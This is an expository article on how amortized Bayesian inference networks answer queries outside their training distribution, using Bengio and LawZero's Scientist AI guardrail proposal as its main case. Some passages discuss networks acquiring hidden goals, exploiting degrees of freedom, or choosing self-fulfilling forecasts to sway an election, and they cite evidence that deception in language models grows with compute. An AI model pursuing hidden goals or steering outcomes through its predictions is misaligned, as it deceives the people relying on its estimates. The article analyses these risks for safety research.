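# Answers of amortized inference networks on queries outside their training distribution

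## What amortized inference is and what it is asked to do

Amortized inference is a technique in Bayesian statistics and machine learning that trains one neural network to approximate the results of many probability calculations, so that each one doesn't have to be done from scratch. Training is slow and takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once. The network can then give an approximate answer to a new question in a single pass. The term "amortized" comes from accounting, and here it means that the computation used in training is spread over all the questions that follow. Scientists use such networks to fit simulation models to data, and analysts use them to make predictions from small tables. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a non-profit organisation he founded, have proposed a more ambitious use in the Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would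 estimate the probability of any statement, including the statement that some action will lead to catastrophic harm.

An amortized inference network returns a number for every query, even one that looks nothing like its training queries. Researchers disagree about how far to trust those numbers. Some argue that because the training objective has a single best solution, enough computation will bring the network to the correct answers. Others hold that this guarantee applies only to queries from the training distribution. A third group thinks the guarantee has little practical value and that users should check each answer before acting on it.

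### Bayes' rule and its cost

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over some unknown quantity before any data arrive. Suppose the unknown is a coin's bias θ, its probability of landing heads. A uniform prior gives every bias between 0 and 1 the same weight. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each value of the unknown; for a particular sequence of n tosses with k heads it is θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the distribution over θ once the data are in. To predict the next toss, one averages θ over the posterior, which gives the *posterior predictive* probability of heads. For the coin this is a ratio of two integrals with a simple value:

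P(heads | k, n) = ∫ θ^(k+1) (1−θ)^(n−k) dθ ÷ ∫ θ^k (1−θ)^(n−k) dθ = (k+1)/(n+2)

Before any toss, the formula gives 1/2. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it gives 8/12, or about 0.67, slightly below the raw frequency of 0.7 because the prior still pulls the estimate toward 1/2.

Few problems allow an exact calculation. The denominator sums over every possible value of the unknowns, and a grid with ten values for each of twenty parameters already has 10^20 points. In many sciences even the likelihood cannot be computed. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for amortized inference, describes models that exist only as simulators. A researcher can run the program forward from chosen parameters, but computing the probability of a given output would require integrating over every random event inside the program. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted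 Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) explains that models built from random causal graphs are harder still, because some of the variables are hidden, the likelihood can be discontinuous, and the number of parameters changes with the graph.

Statisticians have two standard ways around this difficulty. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a long random walk through the parameter values, following rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. These rules use only ratios of probabilities, so the intractable total cancels. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the distribution's parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. Both methods start from scratch with each new dataset, as Simeone and Romano (2025) note in their review *Uncertainty Quantification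 and Data Efficiency in AI*, and this can take a lot of computation. To get one reliable reference answer for a small model with four input features, Hülskamp and colleagues ran 24 chains, with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps.

Amortization replaces the repeated fitting with a function. As *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains, traditional variational inference keeps a separate set of variational parameters for each data point, while the amortized version uses one global inference network to compute those parameters from the data point. In one test in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021), a trained network came closer to the correct predictions than a leading MCMC method and ran 1,000 to 8,000 times faster.

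### Training one network for all queries

A *query* is a pair (x, y), where x is the evidence and y is the variable or statement whose probability someone wants. For the coin, x is the pair of counts k and n, and y is the next toss. Training draws queries from a *training query distribution*, written π. Let p(v | x, y) be the correct posterior probability that y takes the value v, and q(v | x, y) the probability that the network reports. Training adjusts the network to make the following average as small as possible:

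L(q) = E over (x, y) ∼ π of E over v ∼ p(· | x, y) of [ −log q(v | x, y) ]

The quantity in brackets is the *log loss*: the less probability the network gave to the value that turned up, the larger the loss.

Training on this objective doesn't require knowing the correct probabilities. Suppose a coin network learns only from sequences of up to 20 tosses. The training program picks a length n uniformly from 0 to 20, draws a bias θ from the uniform prior, simulates n tosses and counts the heads. Then it simulates one more toss and adjusts the network to give that result a slightly higher probability. It repeats this millions of times. Any single extra toss is a poor guide to the right answer, but two thirds of the simulated cases with 7 heads in 10 tosses are followed by heads, so reporting 2/3 gives the lowest average loss on those cases.

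That last step depends on a property of the log loss. A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is lowest only when the reported probability is the correct one. For a single query, dropping x and y from the notation, two lines are enough to show that the log loss qualifies:

−Σ p(v) log q(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)] ≥ −log Σ p(v) · [q(v)/p(v)] ≥ 0, with equality only if q = p

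The first term on the right of the top line does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The inequality in the bottom line follows from the strict concavity of the logarithm. In the coin case with a correct probability of 2/3, the average loss is 0.637 for reporting 2/3, 0.693 for reporting 0.5 and 0.838 for reporting 0.9.

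Some reasonable-looking losses don't behave this way. Suppose the loss were one minus the probability given to the actual outcome. If the correct probability of heads is 2/3 and the network reports r, the expected loss is 2/3 − r/3, which is lowest at r = 1. Training on that loss would produce a network that reports a probability of 1 for heads whenever heads is more likely than tails.

Averaged over π, the network's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the average of KL(p‖q) over the training queries. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that for prediction networks this excess is zero only if the network matches the correct predictive distribution on all queries that training can produce, apart from a set of probability zero. The *support* of π is the region to which it gives positive probability. For the coin network, the support consists of 231 pairs of k and n, from no tosses up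 to 20 heads in 20. *Coverage* varies within the support. The empty sequence turns up once in 21 draws, but 20 heads in 20 only once in 441. At n = 21 the formula (k+1)/(n+2) still gives the correct answer, but no term in the loss depends on the network's output there.

### Three families of network

*Neural posterior estimation* is a method for inferring which parameters produced a given dataset. Researchers draw parameters from the prior, run the simulator on them, and train a network to turn the simulated data into a distribution over parameters. Typically one part of the network compresses the dataset into a short list of summary numbers, and another converts the summary into a distribution. Kühmichel and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of a strictly proper loss, usually the log loss, over simulated pairs of parameters and data. The variable of interest stays the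 same in every query and only the data change.

*Prior-fitted networks*, which Müller and colleagues introduced, predict outcomes directly, without first computing a posterior over parameters. The training program draws a synthetic dataset from a prior, hides some of the labels, and trains a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) to predict the hidden labels from the remaining examples. An analyst then gives the trained network a real dataset and a new row, and the network returns a probability distribution for that row's label. The method only requires drawing samples from the prior, whereas MCMC and variational inference require evaluating probabilities, which may be impossible for complicated priors. The network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones on Gaussian processes, a class of models whose exact predictions can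 be computed. The coin network, which predicts the next toss from past tosses, is a small prior-fitted network.

*GFlowNets*, short for generative flow networks, suit a different situation, in which one can compute the weight of any candidate (its prior times its likelihood) but not the total weight of all candidates. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the product θ^7 (1−θ)^3 is about 2.3 times as large at a bias of 0.7 as at 0.5, so a sampler that draws from the posterior should produce 0.7 about 2.3 times as often. A GFlowNet builds a candidate step by step, for instance a causal graph edge by edge. Its training loss compares two products for each sequence of steps. The first is the probability of taking those steps times a learned constant, and the second is the weight of the finished candidate times the probability of undoing the steps in reverse. When the two products are equal for every sequence,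 the network generates candidates in proportion to their weights, and the learned constant equals the missing total. If the network also takes the evidence x as an input, it amortizes over datasets as the other two families do.

### The amortization gap

Even a network trained on a query many times can return a slightly wrong answer to it, for two reasons. First, the network may be unable to represent the right answer. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, for example, the posterior over the coin's bias has a longer tail towards low values. A network that can output only Gaussian distributions cannot reproduce that shape, because Gaussians are symmetric. Second, the network may not output the best Gaussian, because it uses the same weights to answer every other query.

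Write p for the correct posterior, q for the network's output, and b for the member of the same family that fits this one query best. Then

KL(q‖p) = KL(b‖p) + [ KL(q‖p) − KL(b‖p) ]

The left side is the total inference error. KL(b‖p) is the *approximation gap*, the error that remains even after a separate fit to this query. The bracket is the *amortization gap*, the accuracy lost because one shared network answers every query. (Variational methods use the divergence from q to p, as here, while the log loss uses the divergence from p to q. The same decomposition works for either.) If the output is a single probability, as with the coin network, it can represent any correct answer, so the approximation gap is zero and all of the error is amortization gap.

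Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the two gaps in networks that model images. A variational autoencoder has a decoder, which generates an image from a hidden code (here, 50 numbers), and an encoder, which infers a distribution over codes from an image. The encoder performs the amortized inference. For each image in a sample, Cremer and colleagues estimated the image's probability under the decoder, fitted a distribution over codes to that image alone, and compared this fit with the encoder's output. With Gaussian distributions whose dimensions are independent, the average gaps in nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) were as follows.

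| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| 3-bit CIFAR (simplified colour photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

All of these images came from the training set, so the encoder had been trained on every query. On the photographs, training with a much more flexible family of distributions reduced the approximation gap to 1.60, but the amortization gap was 42.12. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 units to 500 cut the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09. The benefit was less clear on held-out images, because a larger encoder overfitted to its 50,000 training images. Networks that learn from a simulator are less prone to overfitting, since the simulator can supply new data at every training step.

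The encoders of 2018 were tiny by present standards, and the figures matter mainly because they come from the first careful separation of the two errors. Recent networks come much closer to the exact answer on familiar queries. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a pretrained transformer was very close to the true Bayesian estimator in cases simple enough to calculate exactly. Hülskamp and colleagues trained prior-fitted networks on a prior for which MCMC could supply a good reference, and the networks' average loss was only slightly worse than MCMC's.

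However, a tenth of the inputs accounted for most of the total divergence, 60 to 66 per cent with 64 rows of data as context and over 80 per cent with 1,024 rows or more. The worst inputs lay near the boundary between the two classes. With 4,096 rows, a length that training had included, the network's probability fell outside the range of all 24 MCMC chains on more than a third of inputs. The chains also disagreed most near the boundary, so part of the discrepancy on any single input may come from error in the MCMC reference, but overall the network's error was several times larger than that of the MCMC runs.

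More training reduces some of this remaining error, but not all of it. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to limited network capacity, finite numbers of simulations and imperfect optimization, and describes one way optimization can stall. If the summary numbers carry no information about some parameter, the part of the network that takes them as input learns to ignore them and returns the prior for that parameter. Almost no training signal then flows back to make the summary numbers informative. Gradient descent leaves this state slowly, if at all, even though a better solution exists.

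In other cases the architecture cannot represent the better solution. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, studied networks that encode each data point separately and then average the encodings. The correct posterior variance depends on the average of the squared features, which cannot be computed from the plain average. In a one-dimensional version with n data points, Young calculates that this leaves an amortization gap in the variance that approaches 1/(8n) when the data are informative. Training cannot remove this gap. If the network also averages the products of features, it has the missing information, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

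Widening a network's scope also reduces its accuracy. The network in *CogFormer* (2026) handles a whole family of statistical models, and for the same number of simulations its estimation error stayed within about 15 per cent of that of networks dedicated to a single model. More simulations narrowed the difference. The loss is modest for such a large gain in scope, but the Scientist AI's scope would be far larger, since its queries would include any statement that language can express. A user who needs more accuracy on a particular query can run extra computation, starting from the network's answer.

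### Three ways for a query to be unfamiliar

The queries a network receives in use follow a *deployment query distribution* λ, which may differ from π. A query is unfamiliar to the extent that it has weight under λ but little or none under π. The mismatch can be in the query's evidence, in its question, or only in the pairing of the two.

A strange observation is evidence x that training rarely or never produced. For 33 heads in 50 tosses, the correct answer is 34/52, or about 0.65, but the coin network was never trained on so long a sequence. An observation can also be strange because the assumed model describes it badly. For example, a coin that wears down as people toss it might give a long run of heads and then a long run of tails, a pattern that simulations of an unchanging coin hardly ever produce. Kühmichel and colleagues call such a mismatch between simulated and real data a *simulation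 gap*, and they contrast its effects on MCMC and amortized inference. However poorly the assumed model fits the coin, an MCMC run that converges still returns that model's posterior, which here depends only on the counts of heads and tails. A network that processes the tosses one by one may return a distribution that is not the correct posterior under the assumed model or any other. In the extreme case, the model gives the data probability zero, as when the coin lands on its edge. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so there is no correct answer for the network to approximate.

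A strange question pairs ordinary evidence with a variable y that the network was not trained to predict. For example, a network trained to predict only the next coin toss might be asked, after 7 heads in 10, for the probability that the next five tosses all come up heads. The correct answer is (8·9·10·11·12)/(12·13·14·15·16), or about 0.18. Raising the next-toss probability of 2/3 to the fifth power gives 0.13, which is too low because each further head is also evidence that the coin favours heads. The correct next-toss probability after 7 heads in 10 therefore does not determine the answer. This problem does not arise in ordinary neural posterior estimation, where the network's output is fixed to one question. It arises in part for prior-fitted networks, where the user chooses the row to predict, and in full for any system that accepts questions in words.

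A strange combination is a query whose parts are each familiar from training but never appeared there together. Suppose the designers extend the coin network to also answer questions about the next five tosses, but train it on those questions only with sequences of up to 5 tosses, while next-toss questions still use sequences of up to 20. Then someone asks for the probability that the next five tosses are all heads after 14 heads in 18 tosses. The correct answer is about 0.27. The query lies outside the support of π, even though separate checks of the evidence and the question would find nothing unusual. With a thousand kinds of evidence and a thousand kinds of question, there are a million pairs, so a training set of ten thousand pairs could include every kind of each and still leave out 99 per cent of the combinations.

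## The case that a unique correct answer leaves no room for wrong ones

A training set can leave out most of the queries a network will face in use, but those queries still have correct answers. Once the designers have chosen a prior and a dataset, Bayes' rule gives one probability for every question, even one nobody has asked before, unless the question assumes something impossible. Bengio and LawZero argue from this that if the training objective reaches its minimum only where every answer is correct, then a wrong answer means that training is unfinished, and more computation will correct it. They also apply the argument to safety. If the prior and the data determine every answer, they say, then an answer's effects on the world have no room to influence it.

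### From two blog posts to a research plan

The idea first appeared in Bengio's *AI Scientists*, a May 2023 blog post that described two networks. One, the "AI Scientist", generates theories about the world, each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The other is trained to answer questions using only the AI Scientist. Its answers should average over all the theories, just as the coin prediction averaged over all biases. Bengio wrote that as such networks become larger and train for longer, "we are guaranteed that they will converge toward the Bayesian optimal answers".

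Unfamiliar queries were part of the motivation. Bengio criticised existing safety evaluations as spot checks, because they try a finite number of questions and don't show how the system will respond to others. He proposed to estimate, before every action, the probability that it will cause major harm, and to reject the action if that probability exceeds a very small threshold. People could not do this for every action, so a network would have to. The proposal works only if the network also answers untested questions well, and the convergence guarantee was the reason to expect that it would.

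In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio considered what can go wrong before a network has converged. Slightly inaccurate probabilities are a mild problem, since further training can correct them. Giving weight to a bad theory makes a safety check stricter than it needs to be. Bengio thought missing a good theory altogether was much more dangerous. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster under one and a 40 per cent chance under the other. The correct estimate is the average, about 20 per cent, but a network that has never found the second theory outputs 0.1 per cent.

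A GFlowNet in this state can look fully trained. Its loss compares two products for each candidate, one of which includes a learned constant. If the network generates only the first theory, and the constant has converged to that theory's weight, the two products match for every candidate it generates. The loss would be large for the second theory, but training never computes it there. Bengio therefore proposed also training on candidates from a more exploratory generator and including every theory that people have written down, so that the network could miss only theories that humans have also missed. More computation could in principle drive the remaining training errors to zero, which Bengio called a "nice theoretical reassurance".

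Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, turned these ideas into a research plan. They call the network that generates theories the *world model* and the network that answers questions the *inference machine*. For each network they point to training objectives whose minimum is the correct distribution and nothing else. The uniqueness is easy to verify for theories. A GFlowNet with zero loss generates each theory h in proportion to its weight w(h). If two distributions q₁ = c₁·w and q₂ = c₂·w both have this property, then each must add up to one over all theories:

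c₁ · Σ w(h) = 1 and c₂ · Σ w(h) = 1, so c₁ = c₂ and q₁ = q₂

Once the posterior over theories is settled, so is the answer to any query, because it is the weighted average over those theories.

The authors also argue that computation is the only limit on how close the inference machine can get to this optimum. A network that learns from human answers eventually runs short of them, but the inference machine can learn from simulated examples, which the world model can supply in any quantity. The authors compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games generated from the rules, which were far more varied than the records of expert games. Similarly, designers could simulate many dangerous situations that hardly occur in real data and train the inference machine on them. The authors conclude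 that their system should become safer with more compute, whereas they interpret the evidence on current language models as showing that deception increases with compute.

However, the plan requires both that the inference machine converge on the answers the world model implies and that the world model come to include every good theory. Training on simulated examples brings about only the first. If the world model has missed a theory, its simulations will leave that theory out too, and running more of them won't help. The paper acknowledges that finding every good theory is difficult, and compares it to a search for all the world's mountains by someone with poor eyesight and an altimeter, who can make good guesses about where to look but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. The convergence the paper describes holds in the limit of unlimited training, and the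 paper does not estimate how much training a given level of accuracy would take.

### Why a single answer should rule out hidden goals

The argument about goals starts from the premise that the capacity to hold a goal "requires a choice" between that goal and plausible alternatives, as Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview published by LawZero in 2026. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it favours winning over losing, whereas the laws of physics predict where a falling apple will land without favouring any outcome.

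Common training methods leave room for such choices. If two theories fit the data equally well, a network trained to give the observed data the highest possible probability can rely on either one. When the theories imply different answers about whether an action is dangerous, the training objective does not determine which answer the network gives, so something other than the evidence does. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden process with aims of its own could exploit these "degrees of freedom" to influence events. A unique optimum removes them because each query then has one correct probability, and reporting any other raises the loss.

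Self-fulfilling predictions seem to break this rule. In a 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of an election forecast that voters trust so much that they follow it. To put numbers on his example, suppose a candidate has a 90 per cent chance of winning if the published forecast is above 50 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90 per cent and 10 per cent would then both be accurate. A system whose forecast had to be accurate once published could sway the election by choosing between them.

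Bengio's solution is to put the forecast into the question. The network estimates the candidate's chance of winning if the system publishes "10 per cent", and separately the chance if it publishes "90 per cent". Each of these queries has one correct answer, 10 per cent for the first and 90 per cent for the second. Ordinary program code then chooses which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can inspect. This adds a large class of strange questions, since most concern forecasts that the system will never publish. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

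Uniqueness rules out hidden goals only at the minimum of the loss. Above the minimum, many networks have the same loss but can get different answers wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as starting from a random network, which is very unlikely to pursue any goal coherently, and moving towards a predictor with no preferences. They consider both of these safe, and see the difficulty as making sure that the network does not acquire goals in between. LawZero addresses this intermediate stage with a separate argument that dangerous networks are extremely rare among networks with the same loss.

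The posterior itself might also give weight to a theory with a hidden agenda, and a network that reproduced the posterior perfectly would reproduce that weight. The 2025 paper argues in reply that the prior favours short theories. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so an agenda that takes only ten bits to describe makes the theory 1,024 times less probable, and even a moderately complex plan would take many more bits. The paper adds that this threat needs more research.

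### One minimum for a whole family of queries

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Its central component, the Predictor, is a network that takes a query (x, y), a pair of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and returns the probability that y is true given x. It learns from n records. A few report measurements, proven results or program outputs. The rest report only that some source made a claim, for instance that a society's website stated that the Earth is flat. Conditioning the prior on all n records gives the posterior, written Pₙ. The network's function from queries to probabilities is written Q.

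The authors require a training objective J with the following property:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

Here Q counts as different from Pₙ if the two disagree on even one query in a large family of queries up to some maximum length. Any sequence of networks whose loss approaches the minimum must also converge to Pₙ on each query in the family. These are conditions for a future design to meet, and the paper does not prove that a particular objective meets them.

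This requirement is stronger than what the average loss in the previous section provides, because the minimum of that loss determines the answers only within the support of π. A loss of that kind meets the requirement only if it gives positive weight to every query in the family. The coin network trained on up to 20 tosses would fail if the family included longer sequences. If the training program instead picked each length n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, every length would have some weight, and only a network that returned (k+1)/(n+2) for all sequences could reach the lowest loss. The unique optimum would then include the correct answer for 33 heads in 50 tosses, but a sequence of 50 tosses would appear only about once in two quadrillion training examples.

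For a system that answers questions in words, the family of queries is far too large for any training run to cover. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 fragments. Even if only a tiny fraction of these are meaningful queries, almost all of those will never appear in training. Many also concern facts that nobody has recorded directly, such as what a historical figure intended. The proposed method can train on some of these. Whenever a record reports that someone made a claim, training must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the record. The Predictor then has to assign a probability to "the Earth is flat" as well as to the fact that someone said so, and this probability affects how well it explains the data.

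Bengio and colleagues say that their approach turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into "an optimization question". In most machine learning, the training examples do not determine the right answer for a new case, and getting closer to it takes more data. Here the target is Pₙ, the posterior given the data the designers already have. That data and the prior determine the answer to an unfamiliar query, so finding it takes only computation, as with finding a very large prime number. Pₙ may still be wrong about the world if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues promise only that the Predictor will approach Pₙ, and they treat the quality of Pₙ as a separate matter.

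This reasoning seems sound if training drives J to zero, so that Q approaches Pₙ on every query. There are only finitely many queries of bounded length over a finite vocabulary, so the largest error on any of them also goes to zero. It then no longer matters whether users send familiar or unfamiliar queries. But a requirement on where the minimum lies does not show that gradient descent will reach it. Olischläger and colleagues found that training much smaller networks can stall far from a better solution.

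### Epistemic caution and its proof

The authors do not derive convergence in use from their requirement. They list it separately, as Assumption 4.13. Let Q_t be the Predictor after t steps of training, and let λ again be the deployment query distribution. The assumption is that there is a sequence of tolerances δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that

λ( |Q_t(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x)| > δ_t ) → 0 as t → ∞

As training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the Predictor is off by more than δ_t goes to zero, even though the tolerance δ_t is also shrinking. The paper uses the word "assumption" only for informal premises that rest on empirical considerations, not for results it proves.

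They use this assumption to show that confident mistakes become rare. An error of a few percentage points matters little for most purposes, but a guardrail could let a catastrophe through if it reported almost no risk when the evidence pointed to a real one. The authors call the absence of such errors *epistemic caution*. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, they define the failure set F_ρ as the queries for which one of two things holds:

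Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a query belongs to the failure set if the Predictor outputs a probability above 95 per cent when the correct probability is below 90 per cent, or below 5 per cent when the correct probability is above 10 per cent. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of deployment queries in the failure set goes to zero as training compute increases.

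Caution in this sense is a weak requirement. A network that answered 50 per cent to every query would meet it, since it would never be confident and its failure set would be empty at every level. An accurate Predictor is therefore also required to approach Pₙ and to allow for the intended meaning of the statements in its queries.

The proof of caution (Proposition 4.14) takes a few lines. Take any query in the failure set. In the first case, subtracting the two inequalities gives

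Q_t − Pₙ > (1 − ρ/2) − (1 − ρ) = ρ/2

In the second case, Pₙ − Q_t > ρ − ρ/2 = ρ/2. Either way, the Predictor is off by more than ρ/2, so the failure set is no larger than the set of queries with errors above ρ/2. Now use the assumption. Because the tolerances shrink to zero, δ_t eventually falls below ρ/2, and from then on every error above ρ/2 is also above δ_t. This gives

λ(F_ρ) ≤ λ( |Q_t − Pₙ| > ρ/2 ) ≤ λ( |Q_t − Pₙ| > δ_t ) → 0

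For ρ = 0.1, the argument applies as soon as the tolerance is below 0.05.

The proof is correct, but it does not use the training objective, the training queries, Bayes' rule or any property of neural networks. It would work for any two functions where one converges to the other in this sense. Its conclusion about unfamiliar queries therefore depends entirely on the convergence assumption. If λ gives one per cent of its weight to a kind of question on which the Predictor never improves, the assumption is false and the proposition no longer follows. The paper separately requires training to give some minimum weight to queries about safety, but the proof does not use that requirement.

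Even if the assumption holds, it permits some bad answers at every finite stage of training. According to Remark 4.15, any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, which the remark compares to experiments in a new regime that overturn a well-established scientific theory. Such queries become rarer with more training, but how rare they need to be depends on the use. If a guardrail answers a hundred million queries a day and one in a million is in the failure set, it gives a hundred overconfident answers a day. This calculation also takes λ as given. Someone searching for queries that fool the guardrail would change λ so that it contained more of them, and the paper excludes adversarial queries from the scope of its results.

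For safety-critical uses, the authors recommend a margin for error. Suppose the designers want to block any action with more than a 1 per cent probability of harm, and they know that the Predictor's error is at most 0.3 percentage points on all but a small fraction of queries. They can then block every action with a reported probability above 0.7 per cent. This protects against small errors on most queries, but not against large errors on the remaining fraction, which may well consist of the unfamiliar queries.

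The paper claims accuracy only in the limit of unbounded data and compute, and leaves corrections for finite amounts to future work. An appendix states the corresponding result for safety. As the Predictor approaches Pₙ, the guardrail built on it approaches the one that would use the exact posterior. The system is therefore safe in the limit if that ideal guardrail is safe. This is a further assumption, because the small risks of many individual outputs could add up to a large one.

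### Answers in plain words

When the interviewer for 80,000 Hours asked how the Predictor would learn, Bengio gave the uniqueness argument, that the training objective is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor". But he also said that neural networks are "never going to be perfect" and will always make mistakes. To deal with these mistakes, the system would estimate how far to trust each answer and reject questions it could not answer reliably. This estimate would also have to be right on unfamiliar queries, where a network might be as overconfident about its reliability as about the answer itself. Bengio said that the formal guarantees do not depend on this estimate, because they come from the argument that dangerous combinations of errors are extremely unlikely.

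Bengio relied on the structure of language to handle sentences that the system has never seen, since a new sentence gets its meaning from its parts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 essay about the paper, similarly argues that a network cannot predict the world well with reasonable efficiency by memorizing facts, so it must learn general principles such as Newton's laws, which are "likely to generalize in new situations". The essay adds that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

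Uniqueness identifies the answer that the network would give after unlimited training. Learning general principles is a separate reason to expect good answers much sooner, on queries that training never included. This argument matters more in practice, but whether it holds depends on the network. A network that has fitted a flexible curve to each known orbit may do as well on the planets in the training set as one that has learned the law of gravitation, but only the second can predict the orbit of a newly discovered planet.

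The first versions of the system will have even less support from the theory. Bengio told the interviewer that the guarantees require training the Predictor from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model. LawZero nevertheless plans to start with fine-tuned models and small ones trained from scratch, because a full-scale system would cost too much for a non-profit. Bengio described the early version as one "where probably the math doesn't apply, because we don't satisfy all the conditions", but expected it to be good enough for a first guardrail.

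## The case that the guarantee ends where training queries end

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wrote that convergence to the correct posterior "does not require asymptotic data, but 'only' asymptotic compute". The opposing view is that each training step corrects the network's answers to a few queries drawn from the training distribution π, and any improvement on other queries is a side effect that the objective does not measure. If π gives a query no weight, the network's answer to it does not affect the loss, so even unlimited compute may leave that answer wrong. If π gives the query very little weight, even a large error barely changes the loss.

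### What the minimum determines

The result behind this view holds for any strictly proper loss. Write ℓ(q, v) for the loss when the network reports the distribution q and the value v turns up, and d for the expected excess loss on a single query:

d(x, y) = E over v ∼ p(· | x, y) of [ ℓ(q, v) − ℓ(p, v) ]

Because the loss is strictly proper, d is zero where the network's answer is correct and positive where it is wrong. For the log loss, d is the divergence KL(p‖q). Averaging d over the training queries gives the network's total excess loss, ε:

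ε = L(q) − L(p) = E over (x, y) ∼ π of d(x, y)

Suppose that q minimizes L. The posterior p minimizes L too, so ε = 0. For any whole number m, the queries with d above 1/m contribute at least π(d > 1/m)/m to the average, which gives

π(d > 1/m) ≤ m · ε = 0

Every query with a wrong answer has d above 1/m for some positive integer m. The queries with wrong answers therefore lie in a countable union of sets of probability zero, which also has probability zero. So a minimizer equals the posterior *almost everywhere* under π, meaning everywhere except on a set that a training query has zero probability of falling in.

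Changing a network's answers on a set N with π(N) = 0 leaves the loss L unchanged, because L is an average over π and N contributes nothing to it. The minimizers of L are therefore all the functions that match the posterior almost everywhere under π, whatever their answers on the remaining queries.

The result covers both neural posterior estimation and prior-fitted networks, since both minimize an average of this kind.

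### Two coin networks with the same loss

The coin network trains on 231 pairs of k heads in n tosses, with n up to 20. Imagine one version, the *formula network*, that computes (k+1)/(n+2) for every n. Another, the *straight-line network*, works with the log odds of heads, whose correct value is

log(k+1) − log(n−k+1)

The straight-line network has no built-in logarithm, so it approximates log(m+1) with straight segments that join the correct values at m = 0, 1, 2, …, 20, and it extends the last segment beyond 20. Every training pair has at most 20 heads and 20 tails, so the straight-line network and the formula network agree exactly on all of them, and both reach the lowest possible loss. After 200 heads in 200 tosses, the formula network correctly gives odds of 201 to 1 on another head, while the straight-line network gives 21 × 1.05^180, or about 137,000 to 1.

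More training on the same queries does not select between the two networks, because the expected loss has zero gradient at both. The architecture, initialization and optimizer determine whether training produces one of them or one of the countless other functions that agree on the 231 pairs.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. A simple ReLU network that takes k and n as inputs extrapolates only in straight lines once it is far enough from its training data. If the designers instead supply k/(n+2) and 1/(n+2), the correct answer is the sum of the two inputs, and a single linear layer that fits the training pairs will also get every longer sequence right.

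Initialization matters because some units may never become active in training. A ReLU with its threshold at 50 tosses outputs zero on every training query, so no gradient reaches its weights and they keep their random starting values. At 200 tosses the unit is active and adds a random amount to the answer. Plain gradient descent would leave those weights unchanged however long training ran, but weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would eventually remove the unit's effect.

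Kühmichel and colleagues describe the same dependence in scientific applications. They write that when real data differ enough from the simulations, the output may reflect "the training distribution and the network's inductive biases". Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network's architecture and training to favour some functions over others.

The straight-line network's answers on long sequences do not follow from any prior over a fixed bias. Even a network that applied Bayes' rule perfectly could give wrong answers on long sequences, because the training answers do not fully determine the prior. For sequences of up to 20 tosses, the correct answers depend on the prior only through the averages of polynomials in θ of degree 21 or less. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, gives eleven weighted values of θ that reproduce all of these averages exactly.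 A network that applied Bayes' rule to a prior on those eleven biases alone would therefore match all 231 training answers. Since the largest of the eleven is 0.989, this *eleven-bias network* would never give tails a probability below 1 per cent, however long the run of heads.

The table shows the probability of tails on the next toss.

| Tosses so far | Formula network (correct) | Straight-line network | Eleven-bias network |
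|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 20 heads in 20 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 140 heads in 200 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.305 |
| 200 heads in 200 | 0.0050 | 0.000007 | 0.0109 |

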